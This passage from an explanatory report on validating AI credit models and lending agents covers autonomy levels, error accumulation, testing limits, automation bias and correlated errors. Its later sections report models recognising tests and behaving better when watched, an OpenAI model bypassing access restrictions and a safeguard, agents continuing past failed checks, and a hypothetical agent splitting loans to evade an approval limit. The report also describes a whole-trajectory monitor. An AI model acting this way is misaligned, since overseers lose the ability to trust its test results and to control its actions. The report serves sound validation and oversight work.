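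Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission announced in August that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories*. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that the OCC and the FDIC have also adopted a definition of unsafe or unsound practices that focuses on material financial risks. This definition probably makes it harder for an examiner to object to a biased model that costs the bank little.

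Disparate impact still applies to housing under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, although the US housing department proposed in January to remove its own disparate-impact rules. That law covers mortgages but not car loans, though state law may protect someone who is refused one. Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September affirming that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate-impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block them, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

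Data on outcomes can also matter in cases about intent. The Small Business Administration dropped disparate impact from its rules on federally funded programmes in September but still allows unequal outcomes to be used as evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent*. If courts treat credit cases similarly, a bank that measures a disparity and ignores it could create evidence against itself. This risk may lead some banks to fix their models and others to avoid measuring disparities.

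The European Union already prohibits indirect discrimination by race and sex in the supply of services. Its AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Developers of these systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict safeguards. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

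## Autonomy: from validating outputs to validating actions

In every example so far, a loan officer reads the default model's number and decides what to do with it. The fourth premise behind the January 2026 approval is that a person will always make that decision. Suppose the lender now builds an agent that reads each application, requests missing payslips and bank statements, runs the default model, sets the loan amount and interest rate, and sends the money to the borrower's account.

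The default model is still the one the validator approved and is as accurate as before. But the bank's losses now also depend on which documents the agent requests, what it concludes from them and whom it pays. If the agent sends $10,000 to a fraudster, no officer has had the chance to stop the payment, and the bank has to try to get the money back.

Narayanan and Nagaraj rate an agent's potential for harm on a scale from 1 to 10. An agent scores 5 if its recommendations go to a person with authority to decide, and 10 if it can write directly to a credit-decision system without anyone confirming its actions. A lender could move its agent from 5 to 10 without changing any coefficient in the model that predicts default.

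### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The right-hand column applies these levels to the lender.

| Level | User's role | The lender's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The officer works through the application and asks the agent to summarise a bank statement |
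| 2 | Collaborator | The agent requests documents while the officer sets the terms, and she can take over its work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and handles the application, and asks the officer's opinion on unclear income |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything, but needs the officer's consent for consequential steps such as releasing funds |
| 5 | Observer | The agent releases funds by itself, and the officer can read its log or switch it off |

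Autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well the agent does its tasks, and from permissions, which are the systems and actions open to it. An agent that checks documents all night unsupervised has high autonomy, but if it can only read files, its permissions are narrow. An agent that has access to the payment system but asks for approval before every payment has broad permissions and little autonomy. Either agent could be good or bad at its tasks.

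In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a similar distinction at the oil company ExxonMobil. An assessment of an agent's capability sets the maximum autonomy it could have, and the company then chooses that level or a lower one, depending on the risk and on who would answer for a mistake. They compare this to an employee who may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval.

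At the middle of their five levels, an agent may act only if a person approves the action, someone can reverse it, or there is another way to limit the damage. They consider a change to stored computer code reversible, but not a command to a chemical plant. The lender can easily withdraw a request for a payslip and can change an interest rate until the borrower signs, but a payment is hard to recover. It would therefore make sense to give the same agent different levels of autonomy for different actions.

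Validators have few established ways to measure any of this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score shows the lender that the agent can process an application, but gives little indication of whether it will ask for help when it should. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send emails, run commands and manage files by themselves, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner.

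### How errors accumulate

Suppose an application takes the agent 50 steps, and it gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and one error spoils the result, the chance of a good result is

0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%

A validator who tested single steps would report 99% accuracy, but about two in five applications would contain an error. The two-in-five figure depends heavily on both assumptions, as the table shows with the error rate per step held at 1%.

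| Assumption about the 50 steps | Runs without an uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and the agent corrects none | 60.5% |
| Errors are independent and the agent corrects half | 77.8% |
| Errors are independent and the agent corrects nine in ten | 95.1% |
| All errors fall in the same 1% of runs | 99% |
| No run contains more than one error | 50% |

An agent that rereads its work and corrects nine errors in ten is as good as one that makes a tenth as many errors. Dependence between steps can also help. If the agent fails only on illegible scans, and then gets every step wrong, 99% of applications are unaffected. If the agent doesn't correct its errors, the same error rate per step can leave anywhere from 50% to 99% of applications free of errors, so the validator has to test whole applications.

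An early error can also make later ones more likely. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 20% of steps after it, because it is now working from a wrong figure for income. The share of error-free runs is still 60.5%, but the average number of errors per application rises from 0.5 to about 2.5 because the runs that go wrong now contain more errors.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured how success falls with task length, using 10 models and 23,392 attempts. The average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long tasks. The paper reports that success declines faster than it would if each step succeeded or failed independently, and attributes this to agents persisting in an error once they have made one.

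That explanation is incomplete. If the average error rate per step stays the same, clustered errors leave more runs free of errors, so a faster decline suggests that the error rate is higher in long tasks. Another result in the paper supports this. The model GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short tasks before completing even the first part, but 25% of very long ones. It had little time to accumulate errors in those attempts, so the long tasks were probably harder from the start.

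### Situations that the tests never contained

A validator might test the agent on the lender's thousands of old application files, checking at each step whether it does what the loan officer did. Suppose the agent matches the officer 99% of the time. In live use, it then asks an applicant for the wrong year's tax return, and the applicant replies with two returns and a puzzled email. No officer ever made that mistake, so the old files contain no such reply, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how the agent will respond to one.

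In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this problem for systems that learn by copying an expert. Such a system's actions affect its later inputs, which breaks the usual assumption that test data resemble the data in use. Performative predictions similarly change a lender's future borrowers, but here the change happens within a single application.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. Let J be the total cost of a run, with each step costing at most 1. Then

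J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 25, whereas independent errors with a cost of 1 each would add only 0.5. The bound is loose, since an agent that gets every step wrong after its first error would average about 11 wrong steps. But in the worst case the extra cost does grow with T², because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a first error and leaves more steps to get wrong afterwards.

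Recovery again makes a large difference. If one wrong step adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 3, this limit is 1.5 for the lender's 50 steps. Here ε must be the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, so a validator cannot get it from the old files.

Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the learner act, record where it ended up, ask the expert what to do there, and add the answers to the training data. The lender's validator can borrow the method by letting the agent handle applications in a sandbox (a copy of the bank's systems without real money) and asking loan officers to judge the situations it gets into. The old files alone are a poor test because, according to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), error on held-out data often differs greatly from performance once the system acts for itself,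 a problem researchers first observed in self-driving cars in 1989.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that measuring training error differently, with the logarithmic loss, reduces the quadratic growth to linear growth without any interaction with the expert. The result holds when the expert's choices are deterministic, the learner applies the same rules at every step, and the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. When the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable.

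Foster and colleagues' result weakens the claim that copying an expert must fail on long tasks, but it is about how well a learner can do with a given number of demonstrations. Testing only on the officers' files is still not enough, since they agree that the T² link between step-by-step disagreement and live performance cannot be improved in general. Today's agents learn from trial and error as well as from examples, so neither result gives a number for the lender's agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a validation covers only the paths the agent took during it.

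### What a clean test record can show

Suppose the validator runs 1,000 realistic applications through the agent in the sandbox, and it never pays the wrong person. If p is the chance of a wrong payment in each run, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

If an agent passes 1,000 tests without a fault, the validator can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At a rate just below that, the lender could send about 60 of its 20,000 loans a year to the wrong accounts. At $10,000 a loan, that is about $600,000 a year.

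The true rate may be zero, and nothing in the test suggests that it is close to 0.3%. But the bound is roughly 3/n for n clean trials, so ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. Narayanan and Nagaraj ask for at least 500 sample runs from the riskiest agents, mainly to establish a baseline for later monitoring. Even if all 500 were clean, the bound would be 0.6%.

An error rate of 0.3% would be excellent for most kinds of error, but the severity of those rare failures matters more. A bank can tolerate 60 badly worded emails a year more easily than 60 misdirected loans. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that the severity of agent failures is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

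Testers can look for specific faults instead of sampling cases at random. If a tester suspects that the agent accepts forged payslips, she can submit a few dozen forgeries, which will probably show whether it does. Much safety testing works this way, and it is far more efficient than waiting for forgeries to turn up among ordinary applications. However, it finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and it does not show how often they would occur in practice.

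### Repeated trials

The lender also needs to know whether the agent would do the same thing tomorrow, which a single run of each test case can't show. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. Four successes in five attempts give a pass^2 of 6/10.

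Two agents might each handle 90% of applications correctly. Agent A always succeeds on nine out of ten types of application and always fails on the tenth, while Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every application.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Success in all of five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Consistency score | 1.00 | 0.64 |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the consistency score as the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The lender should prefer agent A because, once it knows which applications the agent fails on, it can send them to a person. It can't do that with agent B, which could fail on any application.

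Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but reliability improved only slightly. Models that could solve a task often did not solve it every time, and many gave worse results when someone reworded the instructions. They handled technical faults, such as a tool timing out, better than they handled rewording.

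The newest models broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common remaining violations, which is a concern for lenders. The ranking of individual models is uncertain because 26 tasks is a small sample, and the study used only one agent design for each set of tasks and a language model to judge violations. All the companies' models showed a gap between being able to do a task and doing it every time.

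Reliability also includes stopping when a check fails. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, gave 13 recent models industrial quality-control projects in which each analysis is valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, a factory's measurements are not worth analysing if the gauge is unreliable. The benchmark includes pairs of tasks that are identical up to a decision, where the data make it right to continue in one task and wrong in the other. The models were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not have.

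In 272 decisions, an agent correctly reported that a check had failed and should not have continued. It took the wrong route in 201 of them. A lender's agent would make the same mistake if it recorded that a payslip didn't match the bank statement and then priced the loan anyway.

Peng and colleagues counted any forbidden analysis as an error, even if the agent later disregarded it, so the 19% figure may make the agents' conclusions look worse than they were. Experts who reviewed a sample of the written reports estimated that agents had acted on invalid evidence at such points in 47% of them, with a range of 31% to 61%. Telling the models that they were allowed to stop raised one model's correct stops from 23% to 79%, but that model also began to stop when it should have continued. The other twelve still stopped correctly less than half the time.

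### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes with a given probability. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks in its test set.

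Half of all attempts failing would be useless to the lender, and so would one in five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to extrapolate to higher standards. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains, then doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. Its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance, and the horizon for any other success rate p is

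T(p) = T(50%) × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% this gives 0.32 of the half-life, and for 99% about one seventieth. If 16 hours were the exact 50% horizon for Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon would be 5.2 hours, longer than the 3 hours METR found, and its 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes. METR's usual curve, which falls more gradually with task length, gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes when it passes through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%. Both 99% figures lie far outside the range that METR measured well, and its tasks are mostly in software and research. Even so, a system that can often complete tasks representing two days' work may be dependable only on tasks of a few minutes.

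Ord first thought that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data well, and later concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows from the curve. If some tasks are harder than others of the same length, agents fail the hard ones early, and the long tasks they complete are disproportionately easy. The failure rate then seems to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. On the curve METR uses, this ambiguity arises whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview.

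Repeated runs can help here. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Failures seem to cluster on particular tasks, which makes these agents more like agent A than agent B. Zhao's own estimates for five leading models in METR's older data are evidence against a falling failure rate, but they rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, whether the failure rate falls depends on how METR obtained the human times.

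For the lender, the clustering of failures matters more than the shape of the curve. The lender should run each test application several times and check what the ones that fail repeatedly have in common. If most of them come from self-employed applicants with several bank accounts, for instance, the lender could send such applications straight to an officer.

### Models that recognise tests

All these measures assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly withholding information or breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. After the training, the model also recognised more often in its written reasoning that it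 was being tested. It acted covertly less often when it recognised a test, so the researchers could not rule out that its greater awareness of testing accounted for part of the improvement.

A test result is less reliable when the agent can recognise the test. Suppose the lender's agent skips an identity check in 2% of cases, but never in a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the validator measures a failure rate of 0.4%. If the developer then retrains the agent and it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The validator concludes that the agent is four times safer, although it still skips the check for 2% of real customers.

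More trials would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The lender could make its test cases harder to recognise by replacing invented applications with copies of real ones, including their spelling mistakes and missing pages. It could also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with a sample of its live work. The 2025 finding doesn't show that a loan agent would behave this way, but a validator who relies on tests alone can't rule it out.

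### A model that acted against its instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a rare account of failures that evaluations before deployment missed. The company observed them during limited internal use of a new model that could work on a problem for very long periods, and it paused access.

In one case, OpenAI had told the model to share the results of a research task only on an internal channel, but the task's public instructions for participants were to post results on a public website. The model followed the public instructions and got around restrictions on outside access to do so. In another case, a safeguard blocked the model's attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, and the model found a way past it. The model wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the safeguard.

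Earlier models usually gave up when they met such an obstacle, so OpenAI's restrictions had seemed stronger than they were. Accumulated errors make a long task more likely to fail, but repeated attempts make a model more likely to get past a restriction. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that ends after a few minutes measures something close to the 1% figure.

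OpenAI also concluded that checking one action at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The lender could face a mild version of this problem if an officer has to approve any loan above $20,000 and a borrower wants $50,000. To meet the request, the agent arranges three loans of about $17,000. Each loan passes the check, and only someone who looks at all three can see that the agent has evaded the limit.

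OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can pause it and alert the user. It also created new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and let users see more of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small number of the earlier situations with these safeguards, which caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed actions to be low in severity and restored limited access.

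OpenAI's account gives no rates, and the company judged the severity of the incidents itself. In one case it rated as low severity, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it could stop on the machine it was using, but the command happened to time out. A bank that graded incidents by potential harm might have rated this one more severe. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. However, a week before it published this, other OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

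Two months later, testing before release did find a similar fault. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By then OpenAI had several months' experience of such failures and knew what to look for.

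The two cases are consistent with the limits of finite testing. If a model exceeds its authority in 5% of runs, 100 relevant tests have a 99.4% chance of revealing it. Tests before release are therefore useful against frequent faults that somebody has thought to test for, and in September they kept a faulty model from the public. They are much less effective against a fault that is rare, that emerges only after hours of work, or that nobody has yet imagined.

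### Whether a human approver is enough

The obvious reply is to bring the loan officer back to approve every payment. A person would then still act on the output, so the fourth premise would hold again. The assumption behind Nagaraj and Lee's case for prevention alone would also fail, because she could stop a payment before it went out. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant when someone reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

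The reply works only if the officer notices the errors, and people who receive automated advice often don't. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the instruments themselves.

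Experience only partly protects against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly.

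If the lender's agent made a serious error on 2% of its 20,000 loans a year, that would be 400 errors. Loan officers who caught errors as often as the very experienced radiologists would miss about 220 of them, and officers who caught them only as often as the inexperienced radiologists would miss about 320. These rates may not apply to lending, because a payment to an account in the wrong name is easier to see than a faint shadow on a scan, and loan officers might become more careful after a costly mistake. Still, the lender has no grounds for assuming that its officers will catch nearly every error.

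An officer can also make the opposite error and reject the agent's good decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were greatest in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. An approver is therefore most valuable for the parts of the job that she does better than the agent, such as judging whether an applicant's explanation is plausible.

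Volume makes the problem worse. The lender makes about 80 loans per working day. One officer approving all 50 steps of every loan would face 4,000 requests a day and have about seven seconds for each. Approving only the final payment would give her six minutes per loan, but she would then depend on the agent's summary of the other 49 steps. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that such a summary may present a failed check as successful. OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with its monitor, which it first made cautious and then adjusted to interrupt users less often.

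Some designs require human approval in name only. At the second of Narayanan and Nagaraj's five levels of autonomy, a person can intervene, but the action goes ahead after a set time if she does nothing, so a loan can go through without the loan officer having reviewed it.

Human approval is more likely to work if the lender reserves it for the few actions that are hard to undo, and shows officers the original documents before the agent's recommendation. The approval step also needs validation, just as the agent does. The lender could add 100 test applications with known errors to the officers' queue over several months, block payment on any they approve, and count how many errors they catch. If they catch 60, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and the lender can use that figure to decide how much autonomy to give the agent.

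## Systems of models: failures that no single validation covers

The lender's default model takes monthly income as an input from another model that reads bank statements. Its output goes to a third model that sets the interest rate and a fourth that estimates how much the lender should set aside for losses. A vendor sells the same fraud check to the lender and several of its competitors. The fifth premise behind the January 2026 approval is that a validator can ignore these connections and judge the default model alone.

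Models can be connected in three ways. They form a chain when one uses another's output. They share a source of error when they rely on the same data, vendor or underlying language model, even if they never exchange anything. They interact when each responds to what the others do, as trading programs do in a market. A lender can test a chain it owns, but it can't test its competitors' models or see how they would respond to its own.

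### Improvements that make a chain worse

Errors in a chain can cancel out. Suppose the lender's software overstates both income and debts by 10%. An applicant who earns $4,000 and owes $800 a month appears to earn $4,400 and owe $880, so her debt-to-income ratio is still correct at 20%. If a vendor corrects only the income figure, the ratio rises to 22%. The default model now overstates her risk, although one of its inputs has become more accurate.

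Retraining the default model on the corrected figures would fix this case, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining does not always help. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if the new model scores better on its own test but a model further down the chain scores worse, even after retraining.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants who each earn an average of $4,000 a month. Freelancers default more often because their income is irregular. The old bank-statement model undercounts irregular payments, so it underestimates freelancers' income.

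| | Salaried | Freelance |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Actual default rate | 3% | 9% |
| Old income estimate | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Predicted default rate with old estimate | 3% | 9% |
| New income estimate | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Predicted default rate with new estimate | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The new model estimates every income correctly. But the default model had relied on the old model's mistake to identify freelancers, and without it the retrained default model can only give everyone the average risk. It still predicts the right total of 42 defaults, so a back-test of the total would not reveal the problem. The lender could fix it by adding type of work as an input.

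Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's excess error, compared with the best possible system, into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error arises when the earlier model's output lacks information that the later model needs, as in the lender's case. Approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to use the output well, and estimation error when it has too little training data. A better upstream model can increase any of the three. It can also duplicate information from another upstream model. If the lender replaces one of its two fraud scores with a more accurate one that nearly duplicates the other, the default model loses the information that only the old score provided.

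Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two cameras to estimate distances, and other models use those estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Training the distance model differently reduced its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, one car detector's average precision (higher is better) fell from 39.91 to 38.75, and another's from 33.64 to 32.78. The new distance model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

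One pedestrian detector's score fell much further, from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres. The researchers had trained it on distant pedestrians as well, and the new distance model probably made the distant ones look noisier. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

The drops in car detection are small, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error for them. The pedestrian result is more convincing because the drop is large and a change suggested by the explanation reversed it. The experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but not how often they do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that improving an earlier model often helps the later ones too.

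### Tracing failures through a graph

A bank with hundreds of models needs to know which ones a change could affect. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose turning the model inventory into a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls on it as a tool. If an agent fails its validation tests, the software blocks every agent reachable from it along the arrows.

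The software also scores how badly a failure affects each agent. It adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one. In the lender's chain, the bank-statement model feeds the default model, which feeds the pricing model. If the bank-statement model fails, the default model gains 15 points and the pricing model gains 20. The scores help staff decide what to check first, but they do not determine which agents the software blocks.

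In a loop, every agent is upstream of itself, so Narayanan and Nagaraj treat each pass through the loop as a new set of agents and limit the number of passes.

They prove that the blocked agents are exactly those downstream of a failure, which follows almost directly from the rule. Their only evidence is a simulation with 17 invented agents and 15 arrows between them. They made one agent fail, and the software blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. Their drift monitor flagged exactly the seven affected agents, but they had added artificial drift to those seven. The simulation confirms that the software follows its rules, but it provides no evidence that failures in a real bank spread along the arrows, or that a bank could keep such a graph complete.

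The rule also takes effect only when an agent fails. In the freelancer example, the new income model passes its test with a better score than the old one, so the software would block nothing. But when an agent does fail, the rule blocks everything downstream, however little the later models depend on it. At the lender, a fault in the bank-statement model would stop all lending, even to applicants whose employers confirm their income directly.

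The graph would probably be more useful as a list of what to retest. Before installing the new income model, the lender could use the graph to see that it should also retest the default, pricing and loss models. But the graph shows only connections that somebody has recorded or the software has detected.

### Two checks that fail together

Suppose the lender uses two checks for forged payslips, and each misses 5% of forgeries. If p is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, the chance that both miss the same forgery is

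p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation | Both checks miss | Missed out of 1,000 forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 5% | 50 |

At a correlation of 0.6, twelve times as many forgeries get past both checks as would if the checks were independent. The second check misses 62% of the forgeries that the first one misses. A validator who tests the checks separately finds a 5% miss rate for each in every row of the table, so can't tell which row applies.

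A small test of both checks on the same forgeries would show whether their errors are independent. With 200 forgeries, the first check would miss about 10. The second would also miss about 6 of those if the correlation were 0.6, but probably none or one if the checks were independent.

Adding more checks may not help much. Suppose the correlation arises because all checks of this type give the same answer in 60% of cases and independent answers in the rest. A third check would reduce missed forgeries from 31 to about 30 in 1,000, and no number of further checks would bring the figure below 30. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for groups of agents built on one language model, where the shared model creates a minimum level of risk however large the group becomes.

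A weaker but independent second check would do much better. If the lender switched to one that missed 20% of forgeries, only 1% would get past both checks. But a validator who judged each check alone would recommend keeping the current second check, because it misses only 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to a bank's total model risk. Suppose the lender has ten models, and the error of each has a standard deviation of $1 million. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of their total is √10, or about $3.2 million. If every pair has a correlation of 0.6, it is √(10 + 90 × 0.6), or $8 million. Ten separate validation reports could describe each model correctly without showing which total is right.

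### How often language models make the same mistakes

Buying the two checks from different companies may not make them independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 language models. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that agreement on correct answers would not inflate the result.

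| | First set of questions | Second set of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Actual agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Two models from companies with no publicly known link gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

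The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from the correlation of 0.6 in the payslip example. The lender needs to know how often both models are wrong at once. We should also expect some agreement even without a shared flaw. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and accurate models may choose those more often.

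In another experiment, closer to the lender's situation, the researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This figure probably overstates the problem, because whenever the researchers misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly appeared to make the same error. Even so, the lender has good reason to measure the correlation between its checks' errors before treating the checks as independent.

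Correlated errors can also affect validation if a validator uses one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A validator who grades the lender's chat assistant this way should therefore have people check a sample of the grades.

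### Many lenders using one algorithm

If many lenders buy the same software, an applicant it wrongly rejects may find no other lender. Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring. Each firm used a model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people. Some exclusion is reasonable, since some applicants don't fit the job.

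In credit, such exclusion would make mistaken refusals even harder to discover. If another lender uses a different model and approves the people the first one refused, their payments will eventually show up in credit bureau data. But if every lender refuses them, there will be no payment records to show that the refusals were mistaken.

The overall quality of decisions can also fall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own staff's ranking or that of an algorithm, which is more accurate but ranks candidates the same way for both firms.

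The setting could also be two lenders that each have money for one more business loan, with one excellent business among many applicants. Each lender's staff rank it first half the time and last otherwise. The shared software ranks it first 70% of the time and last otherwise. The table gives a lender's chance of funding the excellent business.

| | Competitor relies on staff | Competitor uses software |
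|---|---|---|
| Lender relies on staff | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Lender uses software | 52.5% | 35% |

Each lender is better off with the software, whatever its competitor does. But if both use it, each has a 35% chance of funding the business, compared with 37.5% if both rely on staff, and the chance that either of them funds it falls from 75% to 70%. This is because both lenders miss the business whenever the software overlooks it, whereas one lender's staff may notice a business that the other's overlooked. A validator at either lender would still correctly report that the software is more accurate than the staff.

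Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two general conditions. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that picks second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose and that makes both firms worse off.

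The theorem doesn't show that real algorithms fall in the harmful range. In the example, harm occurs only if the software recognises the business between 67% and 75% of the time. Above 75%, both lenders gain by sharing the software. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from a different company. The recent models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

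Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also fits personal loans less well than hiring, because lenders rarely have to compete for a single good borrower. For the lender's customers, the greater danger is probably that the same people are refused everywhere. An average can hide this harm, because a shared model can benefit the applicants who are accepted. In the hiring simulations, those who found a job under a shared model were more likely to get one they preferred, because they could choose among several offers.

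### The crowding simulation

Firms that use similar models may also lose money at the same time. Aldridge and Krawciw simulate two trading agents that respond to the same public information, such as a news feed. In each period, agent i earns

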